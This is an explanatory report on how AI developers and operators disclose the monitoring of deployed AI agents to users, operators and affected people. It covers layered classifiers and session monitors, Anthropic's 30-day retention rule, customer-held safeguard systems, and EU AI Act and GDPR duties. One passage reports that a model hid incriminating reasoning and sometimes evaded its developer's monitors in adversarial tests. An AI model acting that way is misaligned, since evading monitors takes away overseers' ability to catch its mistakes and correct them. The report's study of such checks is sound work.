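# Disclosing the oversight of deployed AI agents to users and operators

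## What oversight is applied to a deployed AI agent, and whom does it concern?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to chase a late invoice can look up the customer, read the correspondence, write a reminder and send it. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that agents have more room to misread what their users want because they act with less human oversight.

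Companies watch agents at work, mostly with other software. A monitor is a program, often a second AI model, that reads an agent's inputs, outputs or actions for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. It flags interactions that may need attention, and a flag on a legitimate interaction is a false positive. A safeguard is any measure that blocks, redirects, pauses or limits an agent or its user. A fallback is a safeguard that hands a flagged request to a less capable model. Monitors have to read whatever people gave the agent to work on, so those people have a reason to want to know about the monitoring.

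The developer is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. The operator is the organisation that deploys an agent for its staff or customers, and the user is the person who gives the agent its tasks. An affected person is someone who does not use the agent but whose data it handles or whose interests it affects. Suppose an accountancy firm gives 200 staff an agent that reads client files and sends email, and the agent runs on a developer's servers. The firm is the operator, its staff are the users and its clients are affected persons. A client may never have heard of the developer, but the client's payslips and tax returns pass through the developer's systems whenever staff ask the agent for help with that client's accounts.

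### The 2024 proposal and what followed

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early account of how to watch agents, assesses three ways to gain visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Agent identifiers tell other parties that an agent is involved, and sometimes which one. For example, a bank that receives a payment request could see a tag with an attached card listing the agent's permissions, its goals and the people answerable for it. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens, so that somebody can step in. Activity logs record inputs and outputs for later investigation. These measures are practicable because most capable agents run on a company's servers, where the company can already see the inputs and outputs. The paper calls that company the deployer, a role that the developer and the operator can share.

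Chan and colleagues worried that governments or deployers could use information about agents for surveillance. If agents take over a large part of what people do, information about an agent comes close to information about the person using it, and an intermediary in a central position can collect it more easily than anyone could follow the person around. They proposed collecting data in proportion to risk and giving each reader only as much detail as they need: summary statistics for some purposes, records without names for others, and identifiable logs only where the reader can show a compelling need. Chan's plain-language summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, gives the example of a record that shows an agent opened a certain tool but leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs.

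Monitoring a conversation does not require storing it. A filter in a messaging app can delete a harmful message at once without anyone keeping a log of the chat. Under a contract term called zero data retention, the developer does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them, but a monitor may still read every request. A promise not to store data may also have exceptions. In 2024, one cloud provider kept logs for 72 hours under its no-logging provision.

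Chan and colleagues were not calling for immediate adoption. By September 2026, though, OpenAI had put a monitor on "all tool-using inference" (running the model for customers) in the external deployment of its GPT-6 Astra model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Operators are further behind. In July, Srikumar and Nguyen argued in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026) that mature infrastructure for watching agents at scale did not exist. A bank that logged every reasoning step and tool call would face impractical costs, and the records it needed would still be spread among companies that do not share them. The two accounts are compatible because a developer can watch its own model's traffic, while a bank or an accountancy firm sees much less of the same work.

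### The layers a task passes through

An employee at the firm asks the agent to work out which documents a client still owes for the year-end accounts and to email the client a list.

The first check is the employee. Many agents stop before a consequential action and ask for approval, so the employee sees the draft email and clicks to send it. Each approval covers one action, and the employee who gives it also sees the result. This check becomes less reliable with use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which argues for fewer prompts, reports that users accept 97% of them. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic concedes, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Digital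 Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users auto-approve more but also interrupt more when something looks odd. This suggests a change in how people supervise. Either way, fewer approvals leave more of the checking to automated layers that the employee does not see.

The next kind of oversight is the real-time classifier, a program run by the developer that sorts content into categories quickly enough to stop a response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a misuse system with two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, and sends anything it flags to a slower model that reasons about the content and can block the response. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads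 the model's activations, the internal numerical states from which the model produces text, and holds back the output while a second check runs. The user may see a pause or a blocked answer. Designs of this kind need little computation because most traffic gets only a light check. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running the heavier analysis only on the small share that the light check flagged. The employee's request about missing payslips almost certainly gets only the light check.

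A single message can look harmless in a session that is going wrong, so developers have added monitors that read the whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes this change to the company's internal experience with a long-running model, which took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. The session monitor for Astra reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it acts). The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may send an email before the monitor flags a problem, and stopping the session does not undo that.

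Both users and operators can receive the results of session monitoring. In some products, the user can open an explanation and decide whether the agent may continue. Operators can set up alerts, but according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, these contain only identifiers for finding the affected work, a category of concern and sometimes a reason, with no transcript. Coverage also depends on how the operator connects to the model. OpenAI does not apply this monitor to requests through its Chat Completions interface, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. Some other requests are monitored without automatic stopping. Two firms using the same model can therefore have different oversight, and their staff could not tell from the screen.

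Some patterns emerge only across sessions. The developer can analyse stored traffic to find an account that keeps returning to a forbidden goal in small steps, or several agents whose combined behaviour causes harm that none causes alone. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach set risk thresholds to deeper automated review, which can lead to anything from extra monitoring to a ban. An operator that serves many people can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without acting against the rest. At the accountancy firm, the other 199 employees need not lose access because of one employee's conduct, but the developer can also tell all 200 apart. Developers also study traffic for research, as Anthropic did in the analysis of how users supervise Claude Code, and nobody in the data need be under suspicion.

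Human review, in which a person reads content that a monitor has flagged, is rarer. OpenAI provides for manual review of accounts "in certain cases", and the highest-priority alerts from its production monitoring page its security team. People can read only a small part of the total. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. A reviewer of agents also needs to know the field to judge whether an agent handled a client properly. This layer may matter most to the client, since a stranger may now read a tax return that only software had scanned before. Review can also protect people. Chan and colleagues suggested that users could ask for a human to look at a monitor's decision to stop their agent.

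The operator runs the last layer of oversight. The firm can log which files the agent opened, what it sent and who made the request. Its IT or compliance staff run the log, and managers may read it. OpenAI tells operators to keep the records they need, because its alerts are not a complete audit history. Srikumar and Nguyen propose that firms log according to risk, so that an agent checking loan applications gets closer attention than one summarising meetings. This log particularly concerns employees because their employer can read it.

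### Watching the user and watching the agent

Monitoring addresses two dangers, both described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A malicious person may use the model to mount an attack, or the model may take an action that nobody authorised, with no malicious person involved. OpenAI classes the second as misalignment, a mismatch between what an agent does and what the people directing it intended.

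The same monitor often covers both the agent and its user. Chan and colleagues' list of what real-time monitoring could catch includes breaches of usage caps on particular users, breaches of limits on an agent's tools, and leaks of sensitive information. OpenAI describes separate systems for misuse and misalignment, though both read the conversation. In the accountancy firm's log, the entry showing that the agent sent a payroll file to the wrong address also shows which employee asked for it.

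Monitoring an AI agent also affects people's privacy, because in practice the monitor needs a great deal of their data. Suppose an agent emails a client's payroll file to an address outside the firm. The recipient could be the client's new bookkeeper or a stranger. To judge which, a monitor needs the email and its recipient, enough of the file to recognise it as payroll, and the employee's instruction, without which it cannot distinguish a mistake from a task the employee requested.

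An honest employee at this firm is also more likely to encounter the misalignment monitor than the misuse one. Payroll doesn't involve pathogens or software exploits, so a misuse classifier should clear it quickly. OpenAI's misalignment monitor looks for destructive changes and for problems with accessing and transferring sensitive data, which accountants handle all day.

Misalignment flags and misuse flags imply different things about the user. A misalignment flag means that someone should review the agent's actions. OpenAI states that it does not establish that the user violated a policy, or even that the agent made an error. A misuse flag can count towards action against an account. An employee who is told only that "activity was flagged" cannot know whether the flag concerns the agent's behaviour or their own.

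### Notice of monitoring and its neighbours

Telling people about this monitoring is different from telling them that they are dealing with an AI, as bot-disclosure rules and agent identifiers do. A client who reads "this message was written by an AI assistant" at the foot of an email does not learn who else may read the reply. Publishing a safety report is also different. The Astra system card describes test results and safeguards, including the monitors, but an employee cannot learn from it whether the firm has switched on alerts or keeps its own logs.

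A standing notice is a general statement, given in advance, that monitoring takes place and how. An event notice is a message that a safeguard has just acted on a particular request, session or account. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* is a standing notice on a public help site, while the findings that a user can open after a pause are an event notice. Privacy terms can limit the detail in an event notice. Under zero data retention, for example, OpenAI cannot explain in detail what the monitor detected. Either kind of notice may leave out method detail, which is information on how a monitor decides, such as its signals, thresholds and sampling rates.

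Suppose the accountancy firm has trained its staff to use the agent and turned on the developer's alerts and its own logging, but has told nobody about the monitoring. Knowledge of it would be spread roughly as follows.

| Party | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How its monitors decide, which sessions and accounts they flagged, what its reviewers have read | What the firm's own rules allow, what staff and clients have heard about monitoring |
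| Firm | Its contract, its own logs, the alerts it receives | The developer's thresholds, what the monitors missed, the full reasoning behind an alert |
| Staff | Which actions they approved, which sessions visibly stopped | That managers can receive alerts and read logs, whether a person at the developer has read a session |
| Clients | At most, that the firm uses AI | That a developer's monitor reads their files, that a flag could put those files before a human reviewer |

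No single party could fill all these gaps. The developer can describe its monitors, but it has no relationship with the firm's clients and may not know who they are. The firm can inform every client and employee, but all it can tell them about the developer's monitoring is what the developer has disclosed.

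## What do AI developers tell users and operators about monitoring today?

Developers publish different notices for different customers. Consumer terms and a privacy policy cover personal ChatGPT and Claude accounts. A contract covers a company that connects its own software to a model, and help pages and technical documentation for administrators give the practical details. If the company buys access through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), that provider's documentation matters too. Any of these could apply to the accountancy firm's staff, depending on how the firm set up the agent.

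### Consumer notices

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) tells ChatGPT users about monitoring in one clause. It states that OpenAI uses personal data to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". The policy earlier defines "Content" to include prompts, uploaded files, images, audio, video and data from connected services. A user who links an email account to ChatGPT has to combine the two passages to work out that the monitoring can extend to their email.

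OpenAI keeps conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. It also removes temporary chats within 30 days. Both rules have exceptions for security, safety and legal reasons. If OpenAI bans an account or particular content for breaking its usage policies, it may keep the data to protect its services, and the policy sets no maximum period for this.

The policy is more specific about who else may see the data. Administrators of a business account can access its members' content. Parents whose account is linked to their teenager's account receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. OpenAI may also share information with government authorities, industry peers and other third parties, for example if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. European users can object to some uses of their data and complain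 to a data protection authority, but these rights cover the handling of personal data in general and are poorly suited to contesting a flag.

The same policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, such as companies using its API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model). Customer agreements govern that content. If the accountancy firm's agent runs through the API, the privacy policy an employee finds on OpenAI's website doesn't apply to the client files the agent handles.

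### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many business customers had negotiated zero data retention, but in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew it for its most capable models. The company had been considering its retention policies for some time, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the completion of an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards under 2 April.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic required prompts and outputs from both to be kept for 30 days. It calls models under this rule Covered Models, meaning they represent a large step up in capability and carry elevated risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models by late November, after the company added new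 versions of Fable and Mythos on 31 August and 9 November. The rule applies wherever a customer buys access, including through other companies' clouds.

Forrester, an analyst firm, warned corporate clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements for traffic to these models, with no opt-out. Customers that could not accept this had to stay on an older Claude model, where the old terms still applied. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already retained their conversations. Forrester therefore advises caution about what people put into consumer tools.

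Anthropic's stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. A classifier that checks each attempt separately and then discards it cannot connect them. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be even more spread out. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added the example of stolen credentials. Traffic from a thief using a bank's credentials looks like the bank's own unless somebody can compare it with the bank's usual behaviour.

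Some evidence supports this reasoning, though much of it comes from Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, documented in Anthropic's own threat report. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, which would have been hard to detect with a monitor that retained nothing from earlier sessions. The case for exactly 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" but never shows that 30 days is the right figure.

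The strongest objections came from customers of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies run models made by others. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that prompts and outputs had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock, and that this guarantee had helped the service pass many companies' legal and security reviews. To use Fable 5, customers had to select a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that AWS had given up its position as a neutral party between companies and model developers, which was the main reason to choose Bedrock.

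A regulated company that lets another supplier hold its data needs new contract terms, an updated list of the suppliers that process personal data, and another look at the legal basis for the work. Farris also worried that European companies' data would come within reach of US legal requests. Healthcare organisations had signed with AWS the agreements that US law requires for patient data, but did not know whether they could get one with Anthropic. InfoQ's evidence of customer reaction is mostly Farris's critique and Reddit comments, which cannot show how widespread the problem was. But Anthropic later confirmed much of the criticism, acknowledging that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found models with data retention difficult to use.

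Forrester also found it suspicious that the 30-day window matched a White House executive order on sharing frontier models with the government before release, and it called safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". This is weak evidence of a connection, since the order as Forrester describes it concerns access to models, not to customers' prompts.

Customers also objected to how they found out. According to InfoQ, the retention setting went live in the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. AWS had provided a way to block data sharing across a whole organisation, but described it in a subsection of the documentation and did not announce it. AWS logged changes to the setting under a different source name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so alarms watching the usual name would have missed them. Three days after launch, AWS reported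 that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models, citing a US export control directive. Teams that had switched on data sharing for Fable 5 then had to switch it off themselves.

The arrangement on Bedrock later changed. By 26 July, Anthropic's help page stated that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. By October, AWS's *Data retention* described the original sharing setting as "legacy" and stated that AWS does not share content with model providers. AWS keeps the data, and its staff may review it. An administrator who read only the June notice would now be wrong about which company can read users' prompts.

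AWS gives operators notice that is unusually hard to overlook. It rejects requests to Fable 5 until an administrator selects a setting that allows retention and human review, unless AWS and Anthropic have approved an exemption. But the administrator does this once for a whole account or project, and the employees who then use the agent get no such notice.

### What "30 days" promises

Three notices about the same models describe the retention period in three ways:

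- On its data retention page, as it stood on 23 October, Anthropic states that it retains prompts and outputs "for 30 days".
- On its Covered Models page, as it stood on 24 November, Anthropic states that it retains them for "at least 30 days".
- For Bedrock, AWS gives "up to 30 days".

Suppose the accountancy firm has promised its clients that suppliers will delete their data within 30 days. The AWS wording fits that promise. "At least 30 days" contradicts it, because it makes 30 days the minimum. "For 30 days" seems to fit, but its exceptions conflict with the promise.

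The exceptions differ as well. According to the data retention page, Anthropic may keep data longer in "rare cases" where its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires it. On the Covered Models page, the exceptions are a safety investigation or a legal requirement. Under the first wording, a false positive on a payroll file could be enough to extend its storage, whereas an investigation suggests that somebody has decided to look more closely. Neither page limits the extra time. Anthropic may have meant the same thing on both pages, but a lawyer for the firm would have to plan for the less favourable reading.

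Statements about human review also need careful reading. Anthropic states that, by default, none of its personnel can read retained conversations. Only a small set of approved reviewers can read them, and only through a controlled route, "for example, when content is flagged". A log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. These protections are substantial, but "for example" leaves room for other triggers that the page does not list. AWS states more broadly that it may review content "on any request" to a model that requires human review.

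Some of this detail used to be easier to find. In June, Forrester reported that a white paper in Anthropic's trust centre explained when the company keeps data beyond the 30 days. In July, Anthropic's help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* referred readers to a technical white paper on the risks to retained data and the controls protecting it. By October, the page no longer mentioned the paper.

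### Monitoring data that the developer does not hold

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its mandatory retention rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. OpenAI chose not to follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic announced a comparable system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

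OpenAI accepted Anthropic's main premise that monitors need to look across conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that somebody might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question could come from an honest security engineer, but the two together might point to an attack. The companies also came to agree that the developer's own staff need not read what the monitors read.

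Suppose a thief obtains the accountancy firm's credentials and asks Houze's two questions on different days. Under Private Safety Processing, the firm's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure the firm controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related conversations together and find the pattern. OpenAI then receives the alert's category and severity, without the text, and can use them to decide whether to act. The firm receives the full alert and investigates in its own records. If it appeals, it can share relevant material with OpenAI.

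In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain how software can analyse content that its staff can't decrypt. It does disclose one exception to the promise that nobody at OpenAI will look at the content. If software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review and reporting, even under zero data retention.

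Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would handle the thief somewhat differently. The firm stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account and sets the encryption keys, access rules and audit logging. It must still keep the data for 30 days, and Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans, according to Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The cloud provider runs the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and on the version managed by Google. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the firm's security team can retrieve. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security, so the team has to look up the conversations in the firm's own storage.

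Metz also reports that Anthropic receives an alert, although it cannot open the related data. Anthropic's September announcement mentions only that flags go directly to the customer. A customer relying on the announcement could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would not be told about flags.

In both designs, the customer has to deal with false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that human review still helps to confirm real misuse and clear mistakes, and its system leaves that review to the customer's staff. OpenAI can act against an account based on a category and a severity level, but its staff cannot check the conversation themselves, so a customer with a good explanation may have to give up some confidentiality to prove it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on how the system would handle false positives.

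Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. A large bank can probably assign staff to read the alerts, but a firm of 200 accountants may have one IT manager to do it, and that person may know the employee concerned.

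This also changes what employees need to know. Under the June rule, someone at Anthropic might have read a flagged conversation. When the customer handles flags, the likely reader is someone at the employee's own company. Help Net Security observes that customers had objected only to review by outsiders. Those customers were companies with their own compliance teams, and their employees might well prefer an outside reviewer. Both announcements address the organisation that signs the contract, and neither covers what that organisation should tell its staff.

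Anthropic reports that enterprises dislike adding a data vendor partly because they have to notify all of their customers. When the data stays in a cloud account that an enterprise already uses, the enterprise may no longer have that reason to notify them. This keeps customers' documents safer from outsiders, but customers may lose a chance to learn that a monitor reads those documents.

The phrase "zero data retention" has also become harder to interpret. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the developer keeps no data, but the customer must hold a 30-day record for the monitor to scan. The accountancy firm could accurately tell clients that its AI supplier retains no data, but that statement would leave out the copy in the firm's own storage.

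### How far the new systems have been rolled out

Anthropic began a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November, without support yet for Microsoft Foundry, a Microsoft service that offers Claude. The system has three parts that customers turn on separately: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. If an operator tells its staff only that it "uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards", they can't tell whether Anthropic's reviewers can still read flagged work.

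Access is also limited. Anthropic warns on the sign-up form at *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* that completing it does not guarantee access. In the meantime, Anthropic has offered some eligible customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models for internal business applications. It can change or withdraw that offer, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy continues for non-enterprise subscribers.

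Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* presents these events as a retreat under commercial pressure, noting that customers stayed unhappy even after Anthropic said it would not extend the rule to its latest Opus model. Competition clearly mattered, but Anthropic kept the 30-day retention period and the scanning while making concessions on who holds the data and who reads it.

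The progress of OpenAI's system is less clear. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, states that the rollout began that month. In late November, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese outlet Phoenix, reported that OpenAI's product page listed Private Safety Processing as one half of a business package called Private Intelligence. Neither report mentions the white paper, nor does Metz, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI has published it. If it has not, customers have little beyond the August announcement to explain how the monitoring works.

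The other part of the package is Private Inference, which OpenAI began testing with a small group of customers in November. It uses isolated hardware to hide prompts and outputs from OpenAI even while the model is processing them. Private Safety Processing covers what happens to the content afterwards.

The table sets OpenAI's consumer policy beside the business arrangements.

| | OpenAI, consumer (Europe) | Anthropic, Covered Models by default | OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
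|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses monitoring? | Yes, in a list of purposes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What monitors read | Prompts, files, media, data from connected services | Prompts and outputs | Prompts and outputs across related interactions | Prompts and outputs across a rolling window |
| How long data is kept | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | "At least 30 days" on one page, "30 days" on another | No period given in the preview | 30 days, in the customer's cloud |
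| Who may read content | Administrators, for business accounts | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag | The customer; OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer, if it opts for fully automated review |
| Who receives flags | Linked parents, for serious concerns about a teenager | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without content |
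| What can follow | A ban and longer storage | Human review and longer storage | Enforcement by OpenAI | The customer investigates and decides how to respond |
| Appeal | Data-protection objections and complaints | None described | Yes, by sharing information with OpenAI | None described |

### What OpenAI discloses about monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards mainly address people's misuse of models, although the companies behind them also mention agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI uses a separate misalignment monitor to watch GPT-6 Astra's tool use.

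Customers can learn about this monitor outside OpenAI's safety documents, from its help page on paused chats and its documentation on alerts. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a post about OpenAI's always-on agents, also explains some of the checks on that product to its users, including in a section on "a separate check before dots act". The clause on monitoring content in OpenAI's consumer privacy policy covers fraud, illegal activity, misuse and security. It does not mention that software also checks for mistakes by the agent, although broader purposes in the same list, such as maintaining and improving the service, might cover that.

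OpenAI described the monitor's limits in the safety overview it published at Astra's launch. Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it has more control over what it writes there. In tests where OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. An operator deciding whether to keep its own approval steps would want to know this, but is much less likely to read a safety overview than the instructions for setting up alerts.

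OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from adversarial tests. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Astra may behave better, or the monitor may miss more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's other evaluations support the first explanation, but the drop in flags is weak evidence on its own, given the company's findings on evasion.

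OpenAI also discloses in the overview that it has trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests with both legitimate and harmful uses when monitoring has flagged the user as potentially high risk. A flagged security consultant might get a refusal where a colleague gets an answer, and attribute it to the model's ordinary caution. OpenAI does not state in the overview whether it tells users that they have been flagged.

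## What disclosure does the law require?

Legislators did not have the monitoring of AI agents in mind when they wrote the main EU and US disclosure rules. The EU's AI Act mostly covers the AI systems themselves. Older laws do more to determine what the accountancy firm's staff and clients must be told about the developer's monitors. These are data protection law in the EU, and wiretapping and consumer deception laws in the United States. California and New York have added laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

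### The AI Act and an ordinary office agent

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, from deployers, which use one professionally. Here the developer is normally the provider and the accountancy firm is the deployer. The Act requires the most disclosure for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

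A provider must supply instructions for use with every high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, recognise malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. A monitor that pauses an agent and asks the user whether to go on might count as an oversight measure and so belong in the instructions. A monitor that reports only to the developer probably would not count, and in that case a provider could cover every item on the list without mentioning that the provider reads the deployer's traffic.

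The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. They must monitor the system, report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. They must also tell people when a system in one of the listed fields makes or helps to make decisions about them, and employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. A loan applicant would therefore learn that AI had helped to assess the application, but not that the bank keeps a log of the assessment or that a developer's monitor read it.

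None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before they were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The accountancy firm's agent would probably fall outside them even then, because chasing clients for documents is not a listed use. The list does include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so if the firm bought software that rated employees from their agents' logs, that software would probably be high-risk. The Act classifies a system largely by the purpose its provider intends, and a developer's misalignment monitor is meant to catch agents' mistakes, not to evaluate workers.

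Article 50 does apply to ordinary agents, and has since 2 August 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, as it would be to an employee trained to use the agent. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the rule covers AI agents, but only when they communicate with the person directly rather than through a human intermediary. A client therefore has a right to be told when the agent answers by itself, but probably not when an employee reads the agent's draft and sends it. A firm that builds its own agent on a developer's model and runs it under its own name may count as the provider, and would then have this duty.

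The monitor is an AI system too, but the Commission excludes systems "operating solely in the background" from this duty. The closest Article 50 comes to requiring a monitoring notice is its rule that deployers of emotion recognition systems must inform the people exposed to them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of these systems, which covers inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. A misuse classifier also infers a user's intentions, but it works from text. A classifier that inferred a caller's intentions from the sound of their voice might well be covered. Even then, the Commission does not require the notice to explain the system's purpose.

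Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format, and since 2 December the duty has also covered systems already on the market before August. The client's software can use the mark to detect that AI wrote an email, but the mark contains no information about monitoring.

### What EU data protection law adds

The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place, and the GDPR applies to personal data whatever the system's risk category. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported after the July changes that it was still under negotiation.

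The GDPR puts the duty to inform people on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process their data. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must at that moment state its identity, its purposes and legal basis, the recipients or categories of recipients, any transfers outside the EU, the storage period or the criteria for setting it, and the person's rights. The only general exception is for information the person already has. Before using the data for a new purpose, the controller must tell the person what that purpose is.

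Article 14 covers personal data that the controller did not collect from the person it concerns, such as the payslips of a client's employees, who may never have dealt with the accountancy firm. The controller normally has up to a month to inform them. Article 14 has more exceptions than Article 13, including when informing people would take disproportionate effort and when the data is covered by a legal duty of professional secrecy. An accountancy firm might be able to rely on either.

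These rules require part of what a notice of monitoring would contain. The firm would have to disclose that it passes data to a technology supplier, that the purposes include preventing misuse, and how long the supplier keeps the data. Anthropic's phrase "at least 30 days" would be a poor answer to the last point, because it gives only a minimum, not a retention period or the criteria for setting one. But the firm could disclose only the category of supplier, and "security and prevention of misuse" would not tell most clients that an AI model reads their tax returns.

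People can learn more by asking, because Article 15 gives them a right to a copy of their data and to much of the same information, usually within a month. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person who asks can normally obtain the names of the recipients, not just the categories of recipient. In a case about a Finnish bank that year, it ruled that a customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his data, but usually not which members of staff had done so. By the same reasoning, a client whose payroll file went to human review could ask when and why that happened.

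#### Controller or processor?

A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. When a model drafts an email for the accountancy firm, the firm is the controller and the developer is its processor. The developer's role is less clear when it monitors the same traffic for its own safety purposes.

A developer can argue that it is still a processor. Security checks are part of running a reliable service, and a customer that signs a contract that describes these checks has in effect instructed the developer to carry them out. Customers also benefit directly when monitoring catches someone using their stolen credentials.

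Anthropic's June retention rule shows a problem with this argument. Anthropic adopted the rule partly to catch attackers whose victims might have no connection with the customer. A customer that cannot switch the processing off is hardly giving instructions, even if it can choose an older model. The GDPR treats a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing as a controller for that processing. The case for calling the developer a controller is therefore strong where the developer imposes monitoring and decides whom to ban, but weaker for optional alerts that the operator turns on for its own use.

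The Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation can share responsibility as a controller without having access to the data. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore share that responsibility even when the data stays in the customer's cloud, an option both now offer.

If the developer is a processor, it does not have to notify staff or clients itself. The firm has to give the whole notice, and it depends on the developer for the facts. The developer must supply the information the firm needs to show that the processing complies with the law, but the firm has to know what to ask for.

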